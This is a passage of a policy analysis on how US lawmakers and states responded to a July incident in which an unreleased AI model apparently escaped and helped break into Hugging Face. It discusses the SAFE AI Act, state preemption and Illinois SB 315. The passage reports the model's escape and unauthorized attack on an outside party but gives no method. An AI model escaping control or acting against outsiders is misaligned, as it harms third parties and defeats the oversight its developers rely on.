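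The SAFE AI Act would also allow the regulator to limit how fast a company's models improve, and to require meaningful human oversight of AI development. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in mid-2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced today's models several times. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so Congress could at least prepare for the worst results while the rest of the system was being built.

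Two of the SAFE AI Act's provisions look like responses to the July incident. One would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, and the model that helped break into Hugging Face was unreleased. The other would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. This is moderate evidence that the incident influenced the content of the bill, though people had proposed both ideas before.

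One of the biggest changes was that none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have overridden some state laws, and the FRONTIER Act of July was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with a national standard. The escape can't explain this change, because the July bill came after it. The change probably owes more to the election, which gave Democrats control of both houses from January, and to lobbying of the kind in ARI's letter. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act, was not formally a sponsor of the new version.

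### Before and after July

American officials imposed stronger requirements on companies before the incident than after it. The export controls came five weeks before the break-in became known outside Hugging Face, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires audits, ten days before it did. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315 also requires large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. In the four and a half months after the news, the main federal results were an inquiry, a voluntary accord and bills that had not passed. California's voluntary scheme for evaluators, passed in September, did not bind developers either.

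Evidence of a capability, before any disaster, was apparently enough to produce an executive order and the withdrawal of two models. This counts against the common view that governments act only after something goes wrong. Governments may be easier to persuade about hacking than about other dangers, because security officials could watch a model attack their own systems, and nobody can give a minister a comparable demonstration of an epidemic.

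The comparison has serious limits, since one incident can't show how officials respond to incidents in general. This one did little damage, and a break-in that closed hospitals might have changed the law within weeks. Laws also take time to pass, so the December bills may turn out to be the main effect of the July incident. Illinois legislators worked on SB 315 long before the governor signed it, and the autumn election campaign left Congress few days to pass anything.

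The incident's clearest effect was to draw attention. It led to an investigation and strengthened the case for bills that were ready to introduce, much as Hurricane Katrina helped California win approval for flood defences that experts had already requested. GAO's covert test had a similar effect in November, when it got onto a Senate committee's agenda. Neither event had an agreed next step, so officials still had to argue about what to do.
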